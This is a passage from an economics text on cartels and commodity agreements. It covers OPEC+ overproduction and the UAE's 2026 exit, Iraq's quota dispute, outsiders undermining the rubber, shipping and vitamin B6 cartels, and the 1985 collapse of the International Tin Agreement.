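Most of the recent compliance figures cover eight countries that in 2023 made extra cuts they called voluntary: Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman. Argus Media (2025) reported that those that overproduced exceeded their targets by an average of 300,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and February 2025. By July 2025 the average since January 2024 had fallen to 252,000. That is less than 1% of the eight countries' combined target of 33.3 million in early 2026.

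Iraq and Kazakhstan differ greatly, which the average does not show. The table compares the excess production that four countries still had to make up in September 2025 (Argus Media, *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans*, 2025) and in February 2026 (Shafaq News, *OPEC*, 2026). The targets come from Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026). The last column converts the February excess into days of production at the target rate.

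| Country | Target, early 2026 (million barrels a day) | Outstanding excess, September 2025 (sum of monthly figures, millions) | Outstanding excess, February 2026 (same measure) | Days of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1.57 | 2.63 | 3.49 | 67 |
| Iraq | 4.27 | 1.40 | 0.61 | 4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Oman | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1 |

Iraq reduced its overproduction by more than half in five months, while Kazakhstan's grew by a third. Kazakhstan had promised to produce 10,000 barrels a day below its target in September 2025 and 650,000 below it in June 2026, leaving nearly all the cuts to the end. The June cut would have put its output about 40% below target.

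Later schedules show the four countries falling further behind. In early February, they planned cuts for February to June that added up to 3.67 million barrels a day. A month later, TASS's *OPEC+ countries to compensate 3.944 mln bpd of overproduced oil by July* (2026) reported a plan with 3.94 million for the same five months, including 3.22 million for March to June. Fakti's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026) reported that the next plan raised the March-to-June figure to 3.80 million.

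Kazakhstan was still overproducing in October, when the International Energy Agency estimated its output at 1.76 million barrels a day, about 8% above its quota, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment* (2026). OPEC's figure for Iraq, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*, was about 4.49 million, or 1% above its quota. The Iraqi figure is surprisingly high, because more than 90% of the country's oil exports normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war with Iran had almost entirely closed.

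This overproduction is open, since the secretariat publishes each country's excess and the country agrees to a plan to reverse it. Of the three things "cheating" can mean, it is closest to the mildest, a breach that the other members overlook or correct. They corrected Iraq's with some success and in practice overlooked Kazakhstan's. Kazakhstan is a small producer, and a price war to punish it would have cost the others far more than its extra barrels did. Saudi Arabia has also made a disproportionate share of the voluntary cuts, according to bne IntelliNews' *UAE announces its withdrawal from OPEC*. Those cuts leave more room for members that produce too much.

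### Angola and the Emirates

Angola left OPEC in January 2024, after the group gave it a lower target than it had requested. Indonesia, Qatar and Ecuador had already left or suspended their membership since 2016. The United Arab Emirates announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave on 1 May. Its departure was a much greater loss than the earlier ones. The country had been a member since 1967 and pumped 12% of OPEC's oil in February 2026, according to S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026).

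The United Arab Emirates had complained about its quota for years. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that the country's capacity had grown by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, under a $150 billion spending plan. Its quota was 3.4 million. It had also disputed OPEC's assessment of its capacity. The table above suggests that it mostly kept to its quota anyway. Kazakhstan largely ignored its quota and stayed, and a member that can overproduce without punishment has less reason to leave.

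The Emirates could expect to earn more outside the group as long as the other members stayed and kept to their quotas. If the Emirates sold 4.85 million barrels a day instead of 3.41 million, the price could fall by almost 30% before their revenue fell. The extra oil is roughly 1.4% of world consumption. If oil prices responded to supply as strongly as coffee prices did, when withholding 2% raised the price by 10%, the price would fall by about 7% and the Emirates' revenue would rise by almost a third. This estimate ignores the cost of producing the extra oil. If all the other members abandoned their quotas, the Emirates could easily end up worse off.

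The timing of the Emirates' departure does not fit a simple dispute over shares, because the capacity review due in September 2026 should have helped them. Their quota was about 70% of their claimed capacity. Iraq's early 2026 quota was about 87% of the capacity the consultants later assigned it, and the same percentage would have given the Emirates 4.2 million barrels a day. Perhaps they did not believe the other members would grant it. Amena Bakr of the analytics firm Kpler told The National that they wanted the freedom to produce without a quota. If so, a fairer division might not have kept them in OPEC.

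The Emirates' exit also showed how easily a member can leave OPEC. They did not consult Saudi Arabia or anyone else first, according to Foley & Lardner (2026), an American law firm. OPEC's statute typically requires notice until the end of a calendar year, according to another firm, Middle East and Partners Law Firm, but the Emirates gave three days' notice.

### Iraq and the capacity review

Iraq's dispute is easier to classify because its government said what it wanted. Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review* (2026) reports that Iraq was seeking a larger quota in June 2026 and had considered leaving. The oil ministry denied any plan to leave but repeated that quotas should reflect capacity.

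The consultants provisionally put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wanted them to recognise about 6 million. The International Energy Agency separately estimated 4.87 million, so Iraq's figure looks more like a bargaining position than a technical correction. Iraq's quota in the autumn was 4.43 million, or 90% of the provisional capacity figure. At the same percentage, a capacity of 6 million would give it a quota of about 5.4 million. At $70 a barrel, the extra million barrels a day would bring in about $25 billion a year for a government that gets roughly 90% of its revenue from crude oil.

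In late November Iraqi officials asked Saudi Arabia for a higher quota and discussed suspending Iraq's OPEC membership if the group kept refusing one. Saudi Arabia turned down the request, according to a senior Iraqi official quoted in Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that oil ministry officials valued the influence that came with membership, while other officials thought the production limits cost Iraq too much.

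On 29 November ministers endorsed the capacity review as a reference for the 2027 baselines, but gave dissatisfied countries until the end of March to continue talks with the consultants. They put off the decision on output levels until June 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq had held up the review and that Kazakhstan also considered its figure too low. Both countries had records of overproduction. If the consultants had accepted their figures, the new quotas could have allowed some of the output that counted as overproduction under the old ones.

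The next day, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspension or withdrawal, and one of them said it was leaning towards suspension. The oil ministry denied this within hours and called its objection "purely technical". According to Mint's *Saudi minister says OPEC not ‘breaking up’* (2026), the Saudi energy minister said that a country planning to leave would not have asked for more time, and that Iraq had been the first to ask. Iraq was still a member on 2 December, when *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported the denial. Iraq had not gained a higher quota from the threat, but the dispute remained open for another four months.

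### Other explanations

The war is a rival explanation for the Emirates' departure. It began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Iran then attacked its Gulf neighbours and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. The Emirates' output fell by 45% in March to 1.89 million barrels a day, far below their quota, so the quota was not limiting their output in the weeks before they left. The war also made leaving safer, because prices hardly moved on news of the departure and the other Gulf producers could not easily start a price war while much of their own oil was stuck.

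The Emirates seem to have left OPEC because of the quota dispute, and to have done so when the war made leaving less damaging. Iran's attacks on them are a less likely reason, since Iran and Iraq fought each other for most of the 1980s and both stayed in OPEC. The attacks also cannot explain the Emirates' earlier complaints or Angola's exit two years before. Neil Quilliam of the research institute Chatham House likewise described the Emirates' decision as a matter of "timing" rather than "intent".

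The war made the dispute worse for Iraq by cutting its export income. It also gave ministers a reason unrelated to Iraq to postpone quotas. The Saudi minister said it would be "childish" to sign an agreement that members might be unable to carry out. Delegates blamed Iraq's objections for the delay, and both accounts may be true.

Poor relations between Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are harder to assess as a cause of the departure. The Hitavada's *UAE to leave OPEC from May 1* (2026) describes them as "increasingly frosty" and mentions them alongside the production limits. The lack of consultation suggests distrust. But Saudi Arabia is OPEC's de facto leader, so years of arguing over a quota would have damaged relations anyway. Showing that the rift was an independent cause would require evidence that the Emirates would have refused even a quota they considered fair.

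A producer that expects demand for oil to decline has reason to sell quickly, because oil left in the ground may be worth less later. It also has less to gain from future cooperation. The Emirates brought forward their goal of 5 million barrels a day of capacity from 2030 to 2027, which might reflect this expectation. In their official statement, however, they forecast sustained growth in energy demand over the medium to long term (The Whistler, 2026). An oil exporter is unlikely to predict falling demand in public, so the statement is weak evidence of what they expect. Either expectation could lead a country with so much idle capacity to demand a higher quota.

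Iraq may also have been under American pressure to leave OPEC. Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that American officials encouraged Iraq's prime minister in the summer of 2026 to consider leaving. Iraq denied any pressure. It had complained that its quota was too low before those talks, although American support would have made a threat to leave more credible.

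### Smaller, or broken down

OPEC had shrunk by December 2026, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman kept setting targets together after the Emirates left. They finished reversing the 2023 cuts in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026) reports that the committee monitoring compliance would still meet every two months. After the November meeting, delegates said the existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027, but the group published no country quotas for the new year.

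Meetings and targets are poor evidence that an agreement still works, since the coffee agreement kept its members and its council after its quotas lapsed in 1972. While war keeps Gulf oil from reaching buyers, a country may produce less than it could for reasons unrelated to its target. Even a deal on quotas in June 2027 would be weak evidence that OPEC's agreement works if the Strait of Hormuz were still closed.

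Whether OPEC has survived will be clearer when shipping returns to normal and members can sell all they produce. If members with spare capacity then keep their output near agreed targets, OPEC will have survived as a smaller cartel. If they produce as much as they can, it will have broken down, even if no other member leaves. Much depends on Saudi Arabia, which would have to produce about 14% less than its October 2026 target to offset the Emirates' extra 1.4 million barrels a day alone.

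## Producers outside the agreement

When the United Arab Emirates left OPEC, it became free to sell as much oil as it could at a price that other countries were still supporting by limiting their output. Any cartel that raises its price gives outsiders the same advantage. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, outsiders ended more agreements than anything else did, yet the two point out that most theoretical models of collusion ignore entry by new producers.

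### What an outsider gains

Suppose an outsider enters the market of the three producers in the earlier example. It has the same cost of 10 per unit and always sells 20 units. If the members sell Q units in total, the price is now 80 − Q and their joint profit is (70 − Q) × Q. They do best by selling 35 units at a price of 45, which earns them 1,225 in total, or about 408 each, while the outsider earns 700.

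| | Output of each member | Price | Profit of each member | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider sells 20, members compete | 17.5 | 27.5 | 306 | 350 |
| Outsider sells 20, members collude | 11.7 | 45 | 408 | 700 |
| Outsider expands to 30, members collude | 10 | 40 | 300 | 900 |
| All four compete freely | 18 | 28 | 324 | 324 |

Colluding now adds about 306 to the members' joint profit, compared with about 506 when there was no outsider. The outsider gives up nothing and gains 350 from the cartel, more than the three members together.

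An outsider of fixed size makes a cartel less worthwhile but no harder to enforce. It reduces the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion, so members will still keep to the agreement if they value next period's profit at at least about 57% of today's.

But at a price of 45, the outsider would like to sell more than 20 units. If it can expand freely, it and the cartel will end up selling 30 units each, where neither can gain by changing its output. Each cartel member then earns 300, less than the 324 it would earn if the cartel disbanded and all four producers competed. So how long the cartel profits from restricting output may depend on how quickly outsiders can expand.

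An outside producer with idle capacity can expand almost at once, but a new firm has to build first and guess what the price will be when it starts selling. The agreement may have ended by then, in which case the cartel's high price will have left the whole industry with too much capacity.

Substitute products limit the price a cartel can charge without adding to the supply of its own good. If buyers in the original example could get an equally good substitute for 40, the three members could not charge more than 40. They would sell 60 units and earn 600 each instead of 675. Buyers who have redesigned their products around a substitute may also keep using it after the cartel's price falls.

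### The Stevenson rubber scheme

From November 1922 to November 1928, Britain restricted rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon under the Stevenson scheme. Rubber had been selling for less than it cost to produce. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, written soon after the scheme ended, Malayan governments were losing revenue, and American financiers had formed a £50 million combine to buy failing estates cheaply. Growers could not organise a voluntary cut because they were too numerous and of too many nationalities.

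Committees assessed how much each estate could produce, and the estate could export a percentage of that amount at a low rate of duty. Exporting more raised the duty to a prohibitive level. The percentage started at 60 and changed each quarter with the average London price. It rose by 5 points if the price had reached 15 pence a pound and by 10 points at 18 pence. It could also fall if the price was too low. The government regarded 15 pence as a fair return on costs of about 10 pence, according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates.

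Customs officers enforced the limit, so an estate could not easily cheat on it, but it did not apply to the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) because the Dutch refused to join. British-owned estates there restricted their exports voluntarily, but they produced only 25% to 30% of the colony's rubber. Leo Amery, the British colonial secretary, acknowledged in 1927 that higher prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", according to Hansard's *rubber output restriction*. He saw no reason to think this would harm British growers in the long run.

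The price rose to 19 pence within three months, then fell to about 12 pence in the second half of 1924, and the export percentage dropped to 50. Demand then jumped because manufacturers introduced a low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber. The survey gives a price of 18 pence in January 1925 and 56 pence in June. The export percentage rose by 10 points a quarter, so it took more than a year to get from 50 back to 100, and growers could not export their full assessed output until February 1926. By June of that year the price was down to 21 pence.

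Griffin calculated that the rubber cartel's price was 400% above marginal cost, the highest markup in his sample, where the average was 45%. If marginal cost was 10 pence, that markup implies a price of 50 pence, which rubber reached only around its peaks in 1925. At a price of 15 pence, the markup was 50%. Marginal cost may have been lower than the official estimate, but Griffin's figure probably describes the scheme's best year rather than its usual effect. Even in that year, much of the price increase came from the new tyre.

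Restriction reduced the British growers' share of the market even before outsiders expanded. If a group that supplies 70% of a market cuts its sales to 60% of their former level, its share falls to 58% without anyone else selling more. In July 1925 Amery told Parliament that there were no accurate statistics for the Dutch colony, but he understood that its rubber-growing area and output had both increased, especially among native growers (Hansard, 1925). Exports from British territories in 1924 were below their 1922 level.

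Much of this growth must have come from trees already in the ground. A rubber tree takes five or six years to produce a commercial crop, and growers planted practically no new trees between 1920 and 1922. Native growers often tapped their trees very heavily, without regard to the trees' lifespan, so they could respond quickly to a high price. According to the survey, they also planted a great deal from 1925 to 1927, partly to replace exhausted trees. Those new trees could not have ended the scheme, because they would not produce a crop until after 1929.

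High prices also led American tyre makers to use reclaimed rubber and to design low-pressure tyres that needed no more new rubber than the old ones. American consumption fell by about 25,000 tons in 1926, although the trade had expected it to rise by the same amount. Some of the fall was temporary, because drivers had bought spare tyres during the shortage and the cheaper tyres soon wore out. Wueschner describes how Herbert Hoover, then the American commerce secretary, opposed the scheme and encouraged new sources of rubber under American control.

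In April 1926 the British government raised its target price to 21 pence. The export percentage would normally have risen if the price had reached that target, but it stayed at 60, by then the minimum, from May 1927 until restriction ended eighteen months later. The price was therefore probably below 21 pence for most of that time. British growers were holding back two-fifths of their assessed output without getting the price they wanted, while most growers in the Dutch colony could sell all they produced. The growth of outside supply is a better explanation than weak demand alone for why the government gave up, because weak demand was the reason for starting the scheme, and a deeper cut would have given outsiders still more of the market.

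### Salt makers and shipping lines

The agreements among American salt producers in the nineteenth century included the country's first known price-fixing cartel. Producers tried fixing prices, limiting output and dividing territories, and some state governments helped them, but new producers could enter the market too easily for the agreements to last. Levenstein and Suslow cite research that reached the same conclusion about American distillers later in the century.

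British shipping cartels were much better at keeping rivals out. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied forty-seven attempts by shipping lines to enter cartel-controlled routes between 1879 and 1929. The cartels admitted some newcomers peacefully and started price wars against others. A typical war lasted about three months and halved the price of shipping to the ports the newcomer served. Some wars ended in two days, and others lasted a year.

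The cartels tended to fight newcomers that were small or inexperienced, had little money, or arrived when trade was poor. This supports the "long purse" theory of predation, in which a richer firm can profit by accepting losses until its rival runs out of money. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that cartels were 40% less likely to attack a newcomer whose owner had high social status. Perhaps the members trusted such owners to keep an agreement, but high status may also have made it easier to borrow money and survive a price war.

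A shipping cartel could fight a newcomer cheaply because it had to cut prices only on the newcomer's routes. If the newcomer lost, it could move its ships elsewhere, whereas a rubber grower's trees stayed in place and would produce again once the price recovered. These cases probably understate how well the shipping cartels deterred entry, because they leave out lines that never tried to compete.

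### Fighting or admitting a newcomer

In the example with an outsider selling 20 units, the three members could start a price war by selling at cost. The outsider would lose its profit of 700 per period, and the members would lose theirs of 1,225. If the outsider then left for good, the members would earn 800 more per period than before the war, so a one-period war would pay for itself in about a period and a half. The war would waste money if another outsider soon replaced the first, as probably would have happened in salt.

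Fighting can also expose an illegal cartel. A cartel of pre-insulated pipe makers tried to drive a competitor, Powerpipe, out of business, and Powerpipe's complaint to the European Commission led to the investigation that ended the cartel. Even so, Levenstein and Suslow found that 36% of the 81 convicted cartels in their sample had tried to exclude outsiders. Members of an electrical carbon cartel, for example, refused to sell graphite to an East German firm and offered all its customers lower prices. Makers of organic peroxides agreed which of them would buy each competitor. Buying outsiders avoids a price war, but it may encourage others to enter in the hope of being bought.

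The members could instead invite the outsider to join. All four would then share a joint profit of 2,025, which is 100 more than the cartel and the outsider now earn in total. But the outsider already earns 700, so it will not accept a quota below 15.6 units at the cartel price of 55. That would leave each original member 9.8 units, down from 11.7 now. The newcomer's quota would be almost 60% larger than theirs, and each of them would gain at most 33.

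An outsider that expects the cartel to continue without it can demand more than twice the 7.2 units that would satisfy a newcomer facing open competition. The members can therefore get better terms by using a price war to convince the outsider that the high price will not last if it refuses to join. Such a price war may be part of the bargaining over admission, as it was when Herbert Dow's company fought the German bromine producers.

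Each time a cartel admits a newcomer, the members must also renegotiate every quota and agree on who gives up how much. With equal quotas, each producer would earn only 405 with five members and about 338 with six. Admitting a newcomer also gives other firms a reason to enter, as it did in German potash.

### Vitamin B6

The makers of vitamin B6 did not admit their new competitors to their cartel, and fought them only when it was nearly over. The Swiss company Roche and the Japanese companies Takeda and Daiichi formed the illegal cartel in January 1991. According to the European Commission's decision, they based their quotas on the world market minus Chinese sales. The price in Europe rose from 51 to almost 80 German marks a kilogram in a year, helped by a shortage after two other producers left the market.

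The Chinese share of the world market grew from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. If total sales had stayed the same, each cartel member would have had to cut its sales by 46% to keep the agreed shares of what was left. In November 1992 Roche tried to stop Takeda from increasing its sales, and the two could not agree on quotas for 1993. Roche later argued that members should sell less as their market shrank, while Takeda thought they could sell more and still keep prices up.

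Roche and Takeda then found that Daiichi was selling below their prices. They decided to match Daiichi's prices but not those of the Chinese producers, who were reportedly selling at a loss. The price fell sharply after mid-1993. By the first half of 1994 the members had concluded that Chinese imports made the agreement unworkable, and in July Roche cut its price by 28% to match Chinese prices. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the collapse to outsiders, but the members had also quarrelled over shares and undercut one another as the market left to them shrank.

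## Changes in demand and the tin collapse of 1985

Chinese exports left the vitamin B6 makers with a smaller market to divide. A fall in demand also shrinks the market for a cartel with no outside competitors, and it can make an agreement worthless even when every member obeys it.

### Quotas that no longer raise the price

Suppose demand falls in the earlier example with three producers, so that the price is now 70 minus their total output instead of 100 minus it. If each member still sells its quota of 15 units, the price drops from 55 to 25 and each earns 225. They would earn the same by competing, because each would now also choose to sell 15 units without an agreement. The quotas therefore no longer raise the members' profits, even if they know that demand has fallen and do not suspect each other of cheating.

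| | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, with quotas | 15 | 55 | 675 |
| After the fall, with the old quotas | 15 | 25 | 225 |
| After the fall, with competition | 15 | 25 | 225 |
| After the fall, with the best new quotas | 10 | 40 | 300 |
| After the fall, with quotas that restore the old price | 5 | 55 | 225 |

The members' joint profit is now highest at a total output of 30 units, so they have to agree how to share a cut of a third. An equal cut is the obvious choice, but they could settle on a wide range of others. At a price of 40, a member with a quota of 7.5 units earns as much as it would under competition. One member could therefore refuse to cut at all while the other two halved their output, and those two would be no worse off than under competition. The agreement now adds 225 per period to the members' joint profit, compared with about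 506 before demand fell, so each member has less to lose if the talks fail.

Restoring the old price would not help, because buyers would take only 15 units at 55, and members with quotas of 5 units would again earn no more than under competition.

A buffer stock can hold the price at 55 without anyone having to negotiate a cut, but only if demand recovers before its money runs out. It buys the 30 units that buyers no longer want at that price, so each member keeps its profit of 675. This costs 1,650 per period, and after two periods the buffer stock holds four times as much as buyers take in one.

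Rogers (1990) explains in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* that a buffer stock is in more danger when prices are falling than when they are rising. If members are slow to raise the target range in a rising market, the manager sells everything and is left with cash, but if they are slow to lower it in a falling market, he is left with a full warehouse of goods that are losing value.

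### The tin agreements

From 1956 governments ran six successive International Tin Agreements through the International Tin Council in London. The council set a floor and a ceiling price, and the manager of its buffer stock had to buy at the floor and sell at the ceiling. He could also buy in the lowest third of the range or sell in the highest third, but normally stayed out of the middle third. In 1968, according to The Spectator (1968), he had to buy all the tin on offer at £1,283 a ton, could buy at prices up to £1,400, and did nothing between £1,400 and £1,516. He had £30 million to spend.

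The council could also limit its producing members' exports, and the first agreement treated these controls as its main instrument. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, calculates that the controls were in force for more than a quarter of the time between 1956 and 1985. Producing and consuming countries each had 1,000 votes, and most important decisions came to require two-thirds of the votes in each group. At first the producing members accounted for about 90% of world output and paid for the whole buffer stock, which was planned at 25,000 tonnes.

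The tin agreement had a mixed record, although observers widely regarded it as a success. In its first twenty-three years, the price was outside the target range for 79 months, or about 29% of the time. The buffer stock ran out of money in 1958 but survived because it had no bank debt. In a 1976 study cited by Mallory and Rogers, Smith and Schink concluded that the stock was too small to have much influence, and that sales from the American strategic stockpile had done more to steady the price. In 1955 the United States held 350,000 tonnes, fourteen times the planned size of the buffer stock.

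The members made two changes that later proved dangerous. In 1965 they allowed the council to borrow against its stock of tin. In 1972, after the pound began to float, the council started setting its price range in Malaysian ringgit, although it still borrowed and traded in pounds.

Members also disagreed about the purpose of the agreement. From 1965 one of the treaty's aims was to raise developing countries' export earnings, while many importing governments wanted only steadier prices. The United States joined in 1976, but by the early 1980s it was selling tin from its stockpile while Malaysia was secretly buying tin to push the price up. Malaysia admitted this in 1986, after losing millions of dollars on the scheme. Unlike ordinary cheating, these purchases raised the price for every producer.

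### A higher floor in a recession

In 1981 world consumption of tin fell to 85% of production. The council nevertheless raised its price range late that year, and in April 1982 it imposed strict export controls to support the new floor. Members cut their exports by almost 40% for three years. Even so, Rogers estimates that production exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983.

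Some of the lost demand was unlikely to return. In six large industrial countries, the share of tin used for tinplate, which tin cans are made from, fell from 39% in 1976 to 28% in 1986. High prices had encouraged manufacturers to use less tin or switch to other materials. *The Collapse of Tin* (McFadden, 1986) gives estimates that imply a 10% price increase reduces consumption by 1% to 6% in the short run. Most estimates of the long-run reduction are 11% to 13%. A high price therefore increases producers' income at first but eventually reduces it, so the policy could look successful for years while it was shrinking the market.

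The sixth agreement came into force in 1982 without Bolivia and the United States, which had both left, and without Brazil, which had never joined. Members planned a buffer stock of 50,000 tonnes, with governments paying for 30,000 and the council borrowing to buy the rest. But governments contributed the equivalent of 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne (Hansard, 1985), or about £139 million.

Brazil, which had the cheapest tin in the world, stayed outside the agreement. Its mine production rose from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988. In 1984 it increased its exports by more than half to 14,278 tonnes, over 10% of the world total. The other producers asked it to join the agreement or limit its exports, but it refused to let an international body restrict a young industry.

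Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about as much tin as Brazil in 1984. Much of the tin they took to Singapore went to a single private smelter, which Malaysia tried without success to persuade Singapore to close. The smugglers were evading their own governments' export controls, so the trade does not prove that any member government cheated, although it would have been hard to tell a government that deliberately ignored smuggling from one that could not stop it.

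### Buying tin on credit

The buffer stock manager, Pieter de Koning, had plenty of tin but little cash. According to council statistics cited by Mallory, the buffer stock bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984. Members' contributions paid for only about a third of this, so de Koning had to finance the rest in other ways.

One way the manager raised money was to borrow from banks, which lent him 70% to 75% of the value of the tin he gave as security. He used the loan to buy more tin, then borrowed against that too. If he could repeat this indefinitely at 75%, £100 of his own money would support £400 of tin and £300 of debt. A 25% fall in the price would then wipe out the original £100.

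De Koning also agreed to buy tin at future dates. In what traders called a "special borrow", a dealer bought tin immediately and agreed to sell it to the council later. The tin stayed off the market but did not count towards the 62,823 tonnes that the council could hold under the agreement, because the dealer still owned it. The quarterly reports on the buffer stock left these deals out. In 1983 Britain and the European Community, among others, tried to get fuller information, but the members could not agree on a change.

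In mid-1985 de Koning's control over supplies briefly worked in his favour. Traders expecting a lower price had promised to deliver tin they did not own, mostly to him, and as delivery dates approached he was almost the only person who could sell it to them. Tin was hard to buy despite the large world surplus, and the extra charge for getting it a day sooner reached £800 a ton before the London Metal Exchange limited it to £90.

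The council's floor price then rose in pounds because the ringgit followed the American dollar, which rose sharply against the pound. A floor of 29.15 ringgit a kilogram was equivalent to £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 and more than £10,000 in early 1985, an increase of over 40% without any decision by the members. This made new purchases more expensive, but it also increased the value of the tin that secured the council's debts.

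The pound recovered in April and May 1985, and the London price of tin fell. Banks wanted more tin as security and metal brokers wanted larger deposits, which de Koning could not fully provide. Anderson and Gilbert suggested in a 1988 article, cited by Rogers, that the council might have held its floor price if the dollar had kept rising.

### The default

In March 1985 the council allowed de Koning to trade below the floor but did not lower it. In May its executive chairman warned members that if the market collapsed, the council's tin would not cover its debts and the members would ultimately have to pay the rest. They could avoid this by lowering the floor, contributing more money or tightening the export controls.

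Canada recommended a lower floor. Malaysia opposed any reduction and had enough votes to block one by itself. Producers were reluctant to cut their exports further because outsiders might sell more. In September a group of producing countries agreed to contribute £60 million, which one speaker in the House of Lords called "a drop in the ocean" (Hansard (1985)). One country offered an early payment in October but never sent it, and the banks froze the council's credit.

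On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it could not meet its obligations. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, with the price at £8,140 a tonne. Auditors found that the council owed £897 million, one-third of it to sixteen financial institutions and the rest to brokers. It controlled 79,385 tonnes of tin, including metal that banks and brokers held in their own names, and had contracts to buy another 63,504. After adjustments, this left about 121,000 tonnes to be valued and probably sold, equal to eight months of world consumption. Every £1,000 fall in the price would cut the value of this tin by £121 million, nearly as much as governments had originally contributed.

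The creditors proposed a new company that would take over the council's tin and sell it over three years. At first, they proposed that governments contribute £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. The British government wanted to protect the London market and offered £50 million on top of its 4% share of the council's obligations, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1986)). Most members had given a revised plan conditional support by March 1986, when Indonesia and Thailand rejected it. Indonesia said its £15 million share of the cost was out of proportion to what it would gain. According to McFadden, the two countries thought the plan would mainly compensate banks and brokers. The rescue therefore also failed because of a dispute over shares, in this case shares of a loss.

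The price of tin fell below £4,000 a tonne in March. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30% of its mines and Thailand 40%, and 13,500 people in the two countries lost their jobs. Bolivia's output fell by more than a third in a year, even though it had left the agreement in 1982.

### Whether the members owed the money

The sixth agreement explained how the members would divide any assets left when it ended but did not mention debts to outsiders. The 1965 agreement, the first to allow borrowing, had made each country liable for such debts only if it consented. The creditors sued the member governments in the English courts, arguing that the council was legally no different from its members, that the members shared its debts like partners in a firm, or that it had borrowed as their agent.

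The High Court rejected these claims in 1987, and the Court of Appeal rejected them by two votes to one in 1988. Lord Justice Kerr held that the council was a separate entity in international law and that nothing in the treaty suggested members had intended to pay its contractual debts. Lord Justice Nourse disagreed because he thought that giving an organisation its own legal personality did not release the members from liability when their treaty did not address the matter. The court added that the members were "at least morally obliged" to see the creditors paid in full. The House of Lords dismissed a further appeal in 1989, and that December the creditors settled for a fraction of what they had claimed.

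The rulings show that members had poor incentives, because a producing country could vote to keep the floor price high, sell its tin at that price and let the creditors take most of the loss when the money ran out. Lenders might have stopped this by refusing credit, but many had assumed that governments would back the council's debts. In February 1984 the Bank of England had told representatives of the London Metal Exchange not to assume this. A few brokers stopped trading with the council, but nobody in authority gave the commercial banks a similar warning.

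### The decisive cause

Weak demand explains why the council accumulated so much tin. It made more than four-fifths of its 1982–84 purchases in 1982, when the recession was at its worst. By 1984 it was buying much less, about £62 million worth at that year's average price. The £60 million that producers proposed in September 1985 would have paid for roughly another year of purchases at that level, but would have done little about the existing debt. A stronger recovery might have saved the council, so de Koning had some reason to gamble on waiting for one.

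Outsiders were more important after 1982. In 1984 the increase in Brazil's exports and the smuggled tin together came to roughly 19,000 tonnes, nearly three times what the buffer stock bought that year. Without this tin, the buffer stock manager might have been able to start selling. But Brazil's surge in 1984 came too late to explain the purchases of 1982.

The refusal to supply more money determined when the council failed and who suffered the losses. It is a less convincing explanation of why the council failed, because more money would have supported a price that drove away customers and encouraged Brazil to expand. Rogers suspects that a less resourceful manager would have run out of money sooner and left much smaller debts.

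The high floor price is the best explanation because it made each of the other problems worse. It discouraged buyers, rewarded outsiders and smugglers, and used up the council's money. Prest (1986) likewise concluded in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. It is uncertain how unrealistic the floor was. The price of under £4,000 after the collapse was probably too low to last, since it was below the average cost of production in every country except Brazil.

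Events after the collapse also suggest that the floor price had been too high. Consumption exceeded production by about 45,000 tonnes between 1986 and 1988, which removed much of the surplus. Producing countries helped by setting new export quotas from March 1987, but these reduced exports by only 8%, compared with almost 40% under the council. Brazil and China did not join the scheme, though they cooperated with it at first. According to Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, their later sales did much to make such controls ineffective.

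If the floor price was the main problem, the members failed to lower it because their bargaining failed. They had seen the danger months before the default but openly disagreed about what to do, and the voting rules gave Malaysia the power to keep a price the council could not afford.

### Natural rubber

The International Natural Rubber Agreement of 1979 faced the same recession with a safer design. According to *Evaluation of the International Natural Rubber Agreements of 1979, 1987 and 1995* (1997), a report by the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, it relied entirely on a buffer stock of up to 550,000 tonnes and had no export quotas. Importing and exporting governments split the cost equally. They paid in cash and could borrow only for the last 150,000 tonnes. The exporting members supplied about 95% of world exports, so the agreement had no outsider comparable to Brazil.

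The manager could buy when the market price was 15% below a reference price and had to buy when it was 20% below. If the market price averaged below the 15% line for six months, the reference price fell by 5% unless the members chose a different figure. It also normally fell by 3% after the manager bought 300,000 tonnes. If members did nothing, the reference price therefore fell, whereas in tin the old price remained.

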